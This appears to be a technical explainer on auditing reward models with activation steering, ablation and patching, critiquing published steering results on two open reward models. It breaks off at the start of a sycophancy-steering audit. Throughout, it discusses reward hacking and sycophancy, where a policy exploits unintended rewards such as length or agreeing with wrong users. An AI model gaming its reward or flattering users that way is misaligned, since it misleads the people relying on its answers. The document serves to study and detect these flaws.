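# Auditing reward models for the concepts they reward using activation steering

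## How a reward model scores text and how steering tests what it rewards

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a second network, the policy, then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the score, including things nobody meant to reward, such as length or agreement with a user who is wrong. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

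Most checks on reward models are behavioural, comparing the scores of two responses written to differ in one respect. Activation steering instead changes the model's internal activations. A researcher picks a direction in those activations that is supposed to represent a concept, adds it while the model processes a response, and measures how the score changes as more of it is added. The software library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which is designed for studying the internals of reward models, includes this test and several others. Steering leaves the text fixed, whereas rewriting a response to make it more agreeable also changes its words, its length and often its content. Showing that a direction represents agreement and nothing else is a separate and harder problem.

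### Learning scores from preference pairs

The training data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one of which a judge has marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Nobody supplies target scores. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it, each item i has a hidden strength p_i, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, turns this into

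P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices probable, which means minimising the loss

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the predicted probability of the human choice is σ(1.5) = 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. With the two scores swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training applies a correction proportional to 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.18 for the correctly ordered pair and 0.82 for the swapped one. At a gap of 5 it falls below 0.01, so pairs that the model already separates by a wide margin contribute almost nothing to further training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) compares this effect to automatically selecting the hard examples.

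Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12.0 and 10.5, but the gap is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding any constant that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. More data does not determine the constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true one only up to an additive constant. Only differences between scores on the same prompt are meaningful, so if an answer about tax scores 4 and a poem scores 1, we can't tell from the scores which is better.

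A steering test stays within that limit because it compares the scores of the same response to the same prompt with and without the added vector, so the unknown constant cancels. Raising the score by one point multiplies by roughly e (2.7) the odds that the response is preferred to a fixed alternative, which would raise a 50% chance to about 73%.

### From tokens to a score

Reward models usually begin as language models of the transformer type. The text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network keeps one vector for each token, 4,096 numbers long in the models that Nadaf examined. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both take the stream as input and add their output back to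 it. The vector that emerges at the end is therefore a plain sum,

h_final = h_embed + Σ (attn_ℓ + mlp_ℓ),

where h_embed is the token's starting vector and ℓ runs over the layers. A language model would turn h_final into probabilities for the next token. A reward model has a single linear layer in that place, the reward head, whose weight vector w_r has one entry per coordinate of the stream:

r = w_r·h + b.

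The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the products, and b is a constant. The standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, uses only the output at the final token. Because that token comes last, attention can bring it information from the whole response.

Reward models are easier to study than language models in one respect, because the output is one number and the direction that matters for it, w_r, can be read directly from the weights. Just before the head, a normalisation step, LN, rescales the stream to a standard size, so the exact formula is r = w_r·LN(h) + b. Nadaf leaves LN out of the algebra but keeps it in the computation. Leaving it out does little harm for small changes, but at large doses the normalisation completely changes the shape of the result.

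### Building a concept vector

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks represent many concepts as directions in activation space. Researchers usually find such a direction using the difference of means.

First the researcher writes contrasting examples. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, a study of biases in five reward models, wanted a direction for expressed uncertainty. They paired plain answers of the form "The answer is X" with hedged ones of the form "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", keeping the question and X the same. The next step is to run every example through the reward model and record the activation at one chosen layer, normally at the last token. Averaging the activations of each set and subtracting gives the concept vector,

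v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it),

and many researchers then rescale v to length one.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as the topic of the question, and keeps everything that differs between them on average. The hedged template above is seven words longer than the plain one, so a vector built from those pairs probably contains a little length as well as uncertainty. The vector also depends on the comparison set. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) distinguishes vectors built against the opposite concept from vectors built against random text, and agreement minus disagreement need not point the same way as agreement minus miscellaneous prose. The test measures the contrast between the two sets, and the concept's name is the experimenter's label for that contrast.

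### Adding the vector and recording the score

To steer, the researcher replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h + αv

and lets the rest of the network run as usual. The number α is the dose, and a negative dose pushes away from the concept. Recording the change in score, Δr(α) = r(α) − r(0), at several doses gives a dose-response curve, and regressing Δr on α condenses the curve into a slope. Nadaf uses the doses −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2.

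A fitted slope captures only part of how reward changes with dose. When the doses lie symmetrically around zero, the slope equals Σ α·Δr / Σ α², and any part of the curve that is the same on both sides cancels out. A reward model that penalised steering equally in both directions would therefore get a slope of zero. With Nadaf's six doses, the two at ±2 also carry about three quarters of the weight. Averaging over responses loses information as well, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) supplements its summary of the curve with the fraction of inputs that move the wrong way when steered.

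The size of one unit of dose depends on how the concept vector is scaled. Nadaf scales every vector to length one, so α is a distance in activation space. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves its vectors unscaled, so α = 1 adds the full average difference between the two sets of examples. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) multiply a steering factor by the largest activation of the concept observed in their data. These choices can change how concepts rank. If two unit vectors have the same slope, but real examples with and without the concept lie 0.5 apart for the first and 5 apart for the second, then going from a typical negative example to a typical positive one moves the score ten times as far for the second. Nadaf's library reports each vector's length before rescaling, which it calls separability. Multiplying the slope by that length gives the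 change in score from a typical negative example to a typical positive one.

### Why the layer matters

Suppose the vector goes in after the last layer, and leave the normalisation aside for a moment. Then

r(α) = w_r·(h + αv) + b = r(0) + α(w_r·v).

The curve is a straight line with slope w_r·v. If v has length one, that slope is the length of w_r times the reward alignment, the cosine between v and w_r. The line is straight because the head is linear, so a random direction would give a straight line just as a concept direction does. Nadaf extracts and steers at the last layer by default, so the algebra predicts the near-straight lines Nadaf reports for Skywork-Reward, an open reward model. The slope and the alignment then measure nearly the same quantity on different scales.

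In the same equation, the term α(w_r·v) does not depend on h, so steering with a given α changes every response's score by the same amount. Steering both responses in a preference pair equally therefore leaves the gap between their scores unchanged. The slope is the weight that the head places on v, and that weight affects a ranking only to the extent that the responses differ along v.

At an earlier layer the added vector travels along two routes. The residual stream carries αv to the end unchanged, because layers only add to it. Meanwhile every later layer receives an altered input and changes its own output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues collect all those changes in a term R(α), which gives, before the final normalisation,

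Δr(α) = α(w_r·v) + w_r·R(α).

For small doses, R is roughly proportional to α, so the curve starts straight, though its slope now depends on all the later layers as well as the head. At larger doses, R may no longer be proportional to α. It can cancel the direct term, which flattens the curve, or outweigh it, which reverses the curve's direction.

Experiments on language models have produced all of these shapes. Across eleven models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that as steering strength grows, the probability of a concept-related word typically rises, peaks and falls, while the share of outputs that show the concept mostly follows an S-shaped curve. Wu and colleagues found that the concept faded again at high strengths when they steered early layers, but kept strengthening when they steered later ones. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026)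 reports that two traits rose smoothly and then dropped sharply, another switched abruptly, and for two more, steering only suppressed the model's usual behaviour. Neither the vector's length nor the layer's depth predicted which pattern a trait would follow. A reward score is a simpler output than generated text, but reward models have the same kind of layers that bend these curves in language models.

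Steering at an early layer can also have no effect. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model, from London towards Paris. At layer 22, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, the middle layer that practitioners usually choose, the same method had no effect. Success depended on whether the concept already aligned with the model's output projection at that layer. Across 24 controlled concept families and five models, a measure of this alignment correlated with the steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. In a reward model, w_r takes the place of the output projection, so a flat curve at an early layer is weak evidence that the concept doesn't affect the score.

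The final normalisation applies wherever the steering vector v is added. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the dose grows without limit, a transformer's output converges to a value that depends on v alone. If a reward head replaces the vocabulary projection, the score tends to w_r·LN(v) + b, or to w_r·LN(−v) + b for negative doses. A plateau at high doses therefore depends on the vector, whatever the response was.

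### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates. Two agreeing responses have activations (3, 2, 4) and (5, 2, 2), and two disagreeing responses have activations (2, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 1). The mean is (4, 2, 3) for the agreeing pair and (2, 1, 1) for the disagreeing pair. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, so the unit concept vector is v = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3).

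A reward head with w_r = (1, −1, 1) and b = 0 gives w_r·v = 2/3 − 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. The length of w_r is √3 ≈ 1.73, so the reward alignment is 1/1.73 ≈ 0.58. A new response with activation h = (1, 2, 2) scores 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. A dose of α = 3, one full natural contrast, moves the activation to (3, 3, 4), which scores 3 − 3 + 4 = 4. The score rises by 3, which matches α(w_r·v) = 3 × 1.

Two separate changes bring the example closer to a real network. The first normalises every activation to length 3, chosen to keep the unsteered response's score unchanged. The second omits the normalisation and steers one layer earlier, with a single neuron in between. That neuron outputs zero until the activation's component along v exceeds 11/3, then subtracts three points from the score for each further unit. The unsteered component is v·h = 8/3, so the neuron switches on at α = 1.

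| Dose α | Score, linear head only | Score with normalisation | Score with a later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −9 | −3.62 | −9 |
| −4 | −3 | −4.70 | −3 |
| −2 | −1 | −1.96 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.53 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.85 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.20 | −4 |
| 10 | 11 | 2.59 | −16 |

With normalisation, the score rises gradually towards a ceiling of 3 as positive doses increase. As negative doses get larger, it falls below −3 and then rises back towards −3, so a curve can reverse even at the last layer if the doses are large compared with the activation. The neuron produces a sharper reversal, which makes the fitted slope misleading. The slope over Nadaf's six doses is +0.43, although a dose of 2 lowers the response's score below its starting value.

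### Ablation and sparse autoencoders

Steering adds something to the activations. Ablation takes something away, to see whether the score depended on it. For a unit vector v, Fein and colleagues subtract the activation's own component along v:

h_ablated = h − (v·h)v.

Ablation is the steering formula with α = −(v·h), so α differs between responses. In the worked example, ablation lowers the score of the response with activation (1, 2, 2) from 1 to −1.67. A second response, with activation (3, 1, 1), drops from 3 to 0. The gap between them shrinks from 2 points to 1.67, so the concept accounts for only 0.33 points of the original gap, even though the steering slope is 1.

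Ablating in the middle of a network is harder to interpret, because later parts can compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) explains that part of this effect is mechanical, since removing a component tends to shrink the activation and the final normalisation then scales up whatever remains. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the rest comes from downstream units that were already offsetting the signal before the ablation. They treat an ablation as one point on a scale of doses and find that downstream units respond linearly along that scale for 68 of the 81 directions they tested across four language models. A small ablation effect therefore does not show that the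 removed component was doing nothing.

Both operations need a direction to work on, and a difference of means supplies one only for concepts that somebody has thought to test. A sparse autoencoder searches without such a list. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary,

h ≈ Σ f_i·d_i + constant,

where d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i, zero for most features on any given text, is how strongly that feature is active. Substituting this into the reward head splits the score into pieces f_i(w_r·d_i), one per feature. The split is approximate, since the reconstruction loses some of the activation.

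The features initially have no names, so people or language models label them based on the texts that activate them. These labels can be poor. Wu and colleagues measured how well different methods detect 500 concepts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Features averaged 0.695 when picked by their labels and 0.917 when picked by their behaviour on labelled examples. The difference of means scored 0.942.

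### Readable, steerable, relied upon

There are three questions to ask about a concept in a reward model: whether one can read it from the activations, whether adding it to them changes the score, and whether the model relies on it when scoring ordinary text. A yes to one does not settle the others.

Reading a concept from a model's activations is the easiest result to achieve and the weakest evidence that the model uses it, because activations hold a great deal of information that the output never uses. Billa trained a linear classifier that identified the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. Wu and colleagues similarly found that directions from linear classifiers detected concepts almost perfectly, scoring 0.940, but worked poorly as steering vectors. On a steering scale from 0 to 2, they scored 0.098, compared with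 0.239 for the difference of means and 0.894 for asking in the prompt.

Researchers have paid less attention to whether a model relies on the directions that steer it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether a successful steering vector recreates the activation that a model produces when it does the task unaided. They steered two language models, Qwen to change present tense to past and Llama to translate English to Spanish. For comparison, they copied in the activations from a correct run at every layer from the steering point onwards. Steering achieved 54% of the effect of this copying in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change in activation between a failing run and a correct one. When shortened to the length of that natural change, they achieved 0.7% and 1.7%.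 In Qwen, several other structured directions of the same length worked at least as well as the intended one, which is why audits need comparison directions.

The paper limits its claim to one task and one fairly early layer per model. Copying in the model's own correct activation at that layer also did almost nothing, so the relevant information may have been elsewhere in the network. Still, the result shows that a vector can control an output at doses that never occur in ordinary use. An audit that steers an early layer of a reward model is open to the same objection unless it compares its doses with the natural spread of activations.

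At the last layer the difficulty takes another form. The line there is nearly straight, so a natural-sized dose has its proportionate effect, and what remains unknown is how far real responses differ along v. Leaving normalisation aside, the concept direction contributes

(w_r·v) × v·(h_chosen − h_rejected)

to the gap between a chosen and a rejected response. The first factor is the steering slope. The second comes from ordinary preference pairs and needs no steering at all. A steep slope multiplied by a negligible difference leaves the ranking where it was, and a modest slope along a direction in which responses vary widely can decide many pairs. Even the product needs some care, because v is rarely perpendicular to every other concept, and part of what it carries may belong to them.

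## Six concepts steered in two open reward models

Nadaf ran the last-layer version of this test on two open reward models with six concepts: agreement, verbosity, helpfulness, formality, confidence and hedging. Both models were built from 8-billion-parameter Llama language models and differ mainly at the output. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (Skywork) has an ordinary reward head with one weight vector. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 computes 19 separate scores, for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt.

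The library builds each concept vector from prompts that each have a positive and a negative example response. It takes the difference between the mean last-token activations for the positive and negative responses, scales it to unit length, and adds it at six doses from −2 to 2. ArmoRM has no single w_r, so the library computes its reward alignment using the plain average of the 19 weight vectors.

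The alignments and slopes below are Nadaf's. The two ratio columns simply divide one by the other.

| Concept | Skywork alignment | Skywork slope | Ratio | ArmoRM alignment | ArmoRM slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | +0.0034 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | +0.0079 | 0.099 |
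| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | +0.0040 | 0.085 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | +0.0063 | 0.102 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | +0.0063 | 0.079 |

Steering Skywork along the agreement vector at a dose of 2 raises the reward by about two points. The average gap between chosen and rejected responses in Nadaf's helpfulness pairs is 6.4 points, so the effect is not trivial.

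Nadaf takes the almost perfectly straight Skywork curves as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a linear direction. The ArmoRM slopes are about 1% as large, which Nadaf takes to mean that ArmoRM's reward does not line up cleanly with any single concept. The published numbers don't support either conclusion very well.

### What the slopes add to the cosines

On Skywork, the slope is about 2.9 times the alignment for all six concepts, with ratios from 2.82 to 2.95. This is consistent with adding the vectors at the last layer, where slope and alignment should differ only by the same factor for every concept. Rounding may explain much of the variation in the ratios. Nadaf ran the models in bfloat16, a compact number format in which values between 8 and 16 are spaced 0.0625 apart. If Skywork's scores fell in that range, rounding could shift a slope of 1 by about 2%.

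The documentation also suggests that the vectors were added at the final layer. Nadaf's instructions for the released package call the six-concept analysis without naming a layer, so the library's final-layer default applies unless that function sets its own. The constant ratio is good evidence for the final layer, but not proof. The ratio would also be constant if the six vectors had been added earlier in the network and nearly everything in them that affects the score was one component they all share, in different amounts. Alignment and slope would then both be proportional to the amount of that component.

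If the vectors were added at the last layer, the 36 steered doses on Skywork add only the factor of 2.9 to what the six cosines already give. The ranking of the concepts is the same in both columns. The experiment also confirms that the final normalisation barely bends the curve at doses up to 2, but a straight line there doesn't show how the model represents agreement, because any direction would have produced one.

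Nadaf also describes the reward signal as containing "a near-pure linear copy of the agreement direction", but the cosine of 0.340 between w_r and the agreement vector corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees. About 12% of w_r's squared length lies along the agreement vector. The cosine is far above the roughly 0.016 typical of a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, but differences between real texts are not spread evenly over those dimensions, so a random direction is a weak baseline.

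When the vector is both extracted and applied at the last layer, steering amounts to a paired-text test on the texts used to build the vector. Leaving normalisation aside, the head is linear, so the slope multiplied by the vector's length before rescaling equals the average score of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. The slope therefore has the same sign as this score gap, which can be measured by running the example texts through the model, without access to its activations. A positive agreement slope on Skywork means that the model scored the agreeing examples above their counterparts on average.

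Steering an earlier layer would avoid that equivalence, because later layers would then have to process the added vector, but it would require choosing a layer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), a study of steering in language models, finds that the layers where steering works depend heavily on the concept, so a single layer would probably work badly for some of the six concepts. For each concept and layer, the study also measures how closely 500 difference vectors, collected from 5 pairs of prompts and 100 questions, agree in direction. Steering is more likely to work at layers where agreement is high, so the same check would be useful here. Nadaf reports neither the number of pairs behind each concept vector nor a comparable measure of their consistency.

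### Why confidence and hedging both raise the score

On Skywork, the confidence and hedging vectors have alignments of 0.261 and 0.245, both positive, even though the two concepts are nearly opposite. Vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions would have alignments equal in size and opposite in sign.

The confidence and hedging vectors have a common part, half their sum, and a contrasting part, half their difference. The common part contributes (0.261 + 0.245)/2 = 0.253 to each alignment. The contrasting part contributes (0.261 − 0.245)/2 = 0.008, which is added for confidence and subtracted for hedging. Almost all of the head's response to these two vectors comes from what they share, so the table gives very little evidence about whether Skywork prefers confident or hedged answers.

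The other four concepts may share the same component. All six alignments on Skywork are positive and lie within 0.05 of their average, 0.291. Nadaf does not publish the cosines between the concept vectors, which would show whether they share it, but does publish them for four other directions (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity). Each of these was built by subtracting dispreferred from preferred responses at the final layer. Their cosines on Skywork range from 0.534 to 0.917, so vectors built this way from different kinds of pairs are evidently quite similar.

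The shared component may plausibly be general quality. Nadaf reports that Skywork ranks 93.5% of a curated set of diagnostic pairs as intended, and that the concept extractor draws on those controlled examples. If the positive example for each concept was usually also the better answer, every concept vector would contain some "better answer minus worse answer", and every slope would be positive regardless of the concept. For example, a hedged answer is better than an overconfident one when the question has no certain answer, and a confident answer is better than a waffling one when the question is easy. Length could have the same effect, as could any other consistent difference between positive and negative examples, even how the responses end. The published numbers are not enough to separate these possibilities. Subtracting the average of the six vectors from each and measuring the slopes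 again would show how much of the effect is specific to the individual concepts.

### The paired texts point the other way

The library also includes behavioural tests. Each probe is a pair of responses meant to differ in one respect. The library reports Cohen's d, an effect size equal to the average score difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A positive d means the model scores the biased version higher on average.

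| Probe | Pairs | Skywork d | ArmoRM d | Nearest concept, Skywork slope | Nearest concept, ArmoRM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 | Verbosity, +0.911 | Verbosity, −0.0032 |
| Confidence | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 | Confidence, +0.766 | Confidence, +0.0063 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 | Agreement, +1.002 | Agreement, +0.0034 |
| Formatting | 2 | −0.95 | +0.91 | none | none |

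On Skywork, all three concepts that have a matching probe change sign. On ArmoRM, only agreement clearly does.

To explain the conflict over agreement, Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards substantive agreement, meaning agreement that is correct, and penalises flattery. This is possible, because a user who is right deserves agreement, and examples of agreement written without sycophancy in mind would mostly show agreement with such users. But the sycophancy probes compare an honest correction with a flattering endorsement of a false claim, so a reward model that penalised only factual errors and was insensitive to flattery would give the same result. Scoring agreeing and disagreeing responses both to users who are right and to users who are wrong would separate the effect of truth from that of agreement. Adding flattering and neutral versions of each response would isolate the effect of flattery.

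The explanation also covers only one of the three conflicts. Verbosity and confidence would each need a similar explanation, perhaps one that distinguishes informative length from padding and justified confidence from bluster. A general-quality component in the concept vectors would explain all three conflicts and the positive slope on hedging.

Chance may explain some of Skywork's negative effects. With two pairs, d depends mostly on how close the two differences are to each other. Penalties of 0.88 and 1.12 points would give a d of about −5.9, and so would penalties a tenth as large. If the reported spread is a sample standard deviation, an ordinary t-test on Skywork's two differences gives p ≈ 0.08 for sycophancy and p ≈ 0.21 for confidence. Nadaf calls these default probes "diagnostic, not statistical" and recommends at least 30 pairs for each type of bias. The negative effects would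 also make Skywork unusual, since Fein and colleagues found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence across five strong reward models. Nadaf suggests that Skywork's training recipe is responsible, which larger probe sets could easily confirm or refute.

The last-layer slope is itself an average score gap between texts, so the disagreement is between score gaps on two small sets of paired texts. It is not evidence that Skywork's internals favour something its behaviour does not.

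### Attribution against patching

Nadaf's main result comes from component attribution, which divides the score among the 32 attention sublayers and 32 MLPs by taking the dot product of each one's output with w_r. In both Skywork and ArmoRM, the final MLP is among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness.

Activation patching tests the same components by intervening. The library runs the chosen response through the model but replaces one component's output with its output from the rejected response, lets the remaining layers run, and records how much the score changes. If attribution identified the components the score depends on, the two rankings would agree. Nadaf compared them across all 64 components, using one preference pair for each of the three dimensions:

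| Rank correlation (Spearman) | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In the Skywork helpfulness pair, attribution assigns 5.60 points to the final MLP and 1.90 to the one before it. Patching those late MLPs has almost no effect, while patching the first MLP moves the score by 30.31 points. Nadaf explains the mismatch by redundancy, arguing that parallel paths compensate for the loss of a late MLP but nothing downstream can repair damage to an early layer.

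That explanation can't work for the final MLP, because only the normalisation and the head come after it, and neither can compensate for it. Replacing its output at the last token should therefore change the score by roughly the amount that attribution assigns to it. A detail in Nadaf's appendix suggests why it might not have. The library copies activations position by position from the start and stops where the shorter text ends, and two responses rarely have the same length. If the rejected response is shorter, the copying stops before the last token of the chosen response, which is the only position the head reads. The final MLP would then show an effect of exactly zero no matter how much it contributed. Nadaf does not give the lengths of the pairs, so this is an inference, but it fits the result better than redundancy does.

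The very large effects in early layers also need cautious interpretation. A change of 30 points is nearly five times the average gap between chosen and rejected helpfulness responses, so the patch did much more than replace a good answer with a worse one. Copying the first MLP's output from one response into another combines each token's activations with output computed for an unrelated token, and every later layer then processes that mixture. Nadaf's library can detect activations that patching has pushed outside their normal range, but Nadaf reports no results from this check for these pairs.

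Nadaf describes the correlations on the package page as "negative to zero, never positive". That is true of the two averages, but two of the three ArmoRM pairs gave positive values. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the Pearson correlation on the same data is +0.42. Six comparisons are too few to establish how attribution and causal importance are related in reward models, and the patching procedure may miss the token that matters. Work on self-repair in language models independently supports the practical advice not to treat a component's contribution to a sum as the effect of removing it. Similarly, a steep last-layer slope for agreement does not show which earlier components put agreement into the activation.

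### ArmoRM's reward direction changes with the prompt

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe how ArmoRM computes its score. They began with an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, froze its layers and replaced its head with a linear layer producing 19 outputs. They trained each output to predict a rating of one quality, using eight datasets. They then subtracted a multiple λ_i of the verbosity output from each output, because most outputs rose with verbosity, and chose λ_i so that the corrected output no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. A small gating network takes the activation at the end of the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights g_i that sum to one. The final score is the sum of the corrected outputs weighted by g_i.

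Apart from a constant, and leaving out the normalisation, that gives

r = w(x)·h, where w(x) = Σ g_i(x)·(w_i − λ_i w_verbosity)

and x is the prompt. For any one prompt, ArmoRM does have a single reward direction, w(x). Steering the last token of the response cannot alter the gate either, because the gate reads a position that comes earlier in the text. The dose-response curve should therefore be straight for each prompt, with a slope that varies from one prompt to the next.

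Nadaf's alignments use the average of the 19 weight vectors, which gives each a weight of 1/19, or about +0.053. ArmoRM's actual weights can be very different. *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, the model card by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, gives the example of a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest coefficient is +0.199, on code complexity, even though the prompt doesn't involve code, followed by −0.109 on verbosity. For this prompt, the average direction has the wrong sign for verbosity and understates code complexity nearly fourfold.

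The steering table shows the mismatch. ArmoRM's slopes come from its real score but its alignments come from the average direction, and their ratio varies from 0.046 to 0.102, while on Skywork it is nearly constant at 2.9. Nadaf acknowledges that the average is an approximation and that the effective direction changes with the input. A better audit would calculate w(x) for many prompts and report how each concept's alignment varies, because an average near zero could hide a concept that ArmoRM rewards on some prompts and penalises on others.

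The ArmoRM slopes are small mostly because the two models score in different units. Wang and colleagues trained ArmoRM's gate with a Bradley-Terry loss in which they multiplied the scores by a learned factor that started at 100. If the factor stayed near that value, one ArmoRM point is worth about 100 Skywork points in predicted preference. On that scale, the helpfulness slope becomes 0.79, close to Skywork's 0.85, and the confidence slope becomes 0.63, against Skywork's 0.77. The models still differ on agreement (0.34 for ArmoRM against 1.00 for Skywork) and verbosity (−0.32 against +0.91). Nadaf's data are consistent with this conversion, since the average gap in helpfulness pairs is 0.08 points on ArmoRM and 6.4 on Skywork.

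Raw reward points can mislead even within one family of models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) trained a newer Skywork model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer answer was chosen. The average reward gap between sound and harmful advice, measured on 799 separate pairs, shrank from 37.06 points to 2.98, but the model still ranked the sound advice higher in about 90% of those pairs. The reward head's weights barely changed, so the shrinkage came from the activations. Anyone comparing reward models by their steering slopes should first divide each slope by the model's typical gap between chosen and rejected responses.

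Cosines have no units, yet ArmoRM's are still about a quarter of Skywork's. Averaging ArmoRM's weight vectors probably lowers them. The average of 19 mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine of only 1/√19 ≈ 0.23 with each of them. If ArmoRM's weight vectors were like this, a concept vector that perfectly matched one of its qualities would have a cosine of 0.23, lower than that of hedging on Skywork.

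### Whether the labelled heads measure what their labels say

Unlike Skywork, ArmoRM has 19 named outputs, so an auditor can check whether an internal direction matches the concept attached to it. An independent researcher ran this check on three datasets and got very different results.

The researcher first took 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot responses, and counted how often each head scored the chosen response higher. Only one of the 19 heads reached the 65% threshold. The helpfulness head scored 43% and the verbosity head 39%, both below chance. On RewardBench, a benchmark whose pairs test particular abilities, 17 of the 19 heads passed.

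Predicting which response people prefer is the wrong test for some of these labels. An accurate verbosity head identifies the wordier response, so it will predict people's choices badly if they often choose the shorter one. The hh-rlhf pairs also mix two instructions, to choose the more helpful response or the less harmful one. Under the second instruction, people may choose a refusal even though it helps less, which could push an accurate helpfulness head's score on this test below 50%.

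NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset allows a more direct test because people rated each response from 0 to 4 on each of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researcher built pairs that differed by at least 2 points on one quality and by no more than 1 on each of the others. The verbosity head gave a higher score to the response people had rated more verbose in 95% of 200 such pairs, and the complexity head matched the human complexity ratings in 86% of 35. The heads for helpfulness, correctness and coherence matched the ratings in only 65% to 67% of their pairs. On the helpfulness pairs, the instruction-following head matched the ratings 71% of the time and the helpfulness head 67%, a difference of eight pairs in 200.

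Several head names in the test, including engagement, relevance and depth, are not among the 19 listed on Wang and colleagues' model card, so some results probably belong to heads other than the ones named. The results for the five HelpSteer2 qualities are the most trustworthy because those qualities are on the list. But ArmoRM learned those five heads from ratings in HelpSteer, the earlier dataset in the same series. HelpSteer2 therefore tests whether the labels carry over to new responses, but provides weaker evidence about whether they would hold for ratings collected in another way.

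The heads' weight vectors are close to perpendicular on average, but their scores are often correlated across 1,600 responses. The helpfulness and correctness scores, for example, have a correlation of 0.94. This can happen because real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and several heads can pick up the same variation. So a small cosine between a concept vector and w_r does not show that the score is unrelated to the concept on real text.

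The targeted pairs could also be used to test Nadaf's concept vectors. On pairs that people rated about equal in everything except verbosity, a verbosity vector should have a larger dot product with the activation of the wordier response. If the dot product were larger for the more helpful response just as often, the vector would be better described as representing general quality.

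## Controls that show whether an effect belongs to the named concept

Nadaf's agreement vector raises Skywork's score by about one point per unit of dose. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how other vectors of similar strength would change the score. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, made this comparison for a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They preregistered the audit, fixing its tests and thresholds before seeing the results. They steered Qwen3-14B, a language model rather than a reward model, but most of their method carries over to reward models.

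### One vector against 960 others

The team built the vector as a difference of means at layer 28 and added it at every token after the prompt. This shifted Qwen's preference between a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer by an average of 4.23 logits over 128 questions. Logits are the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities.

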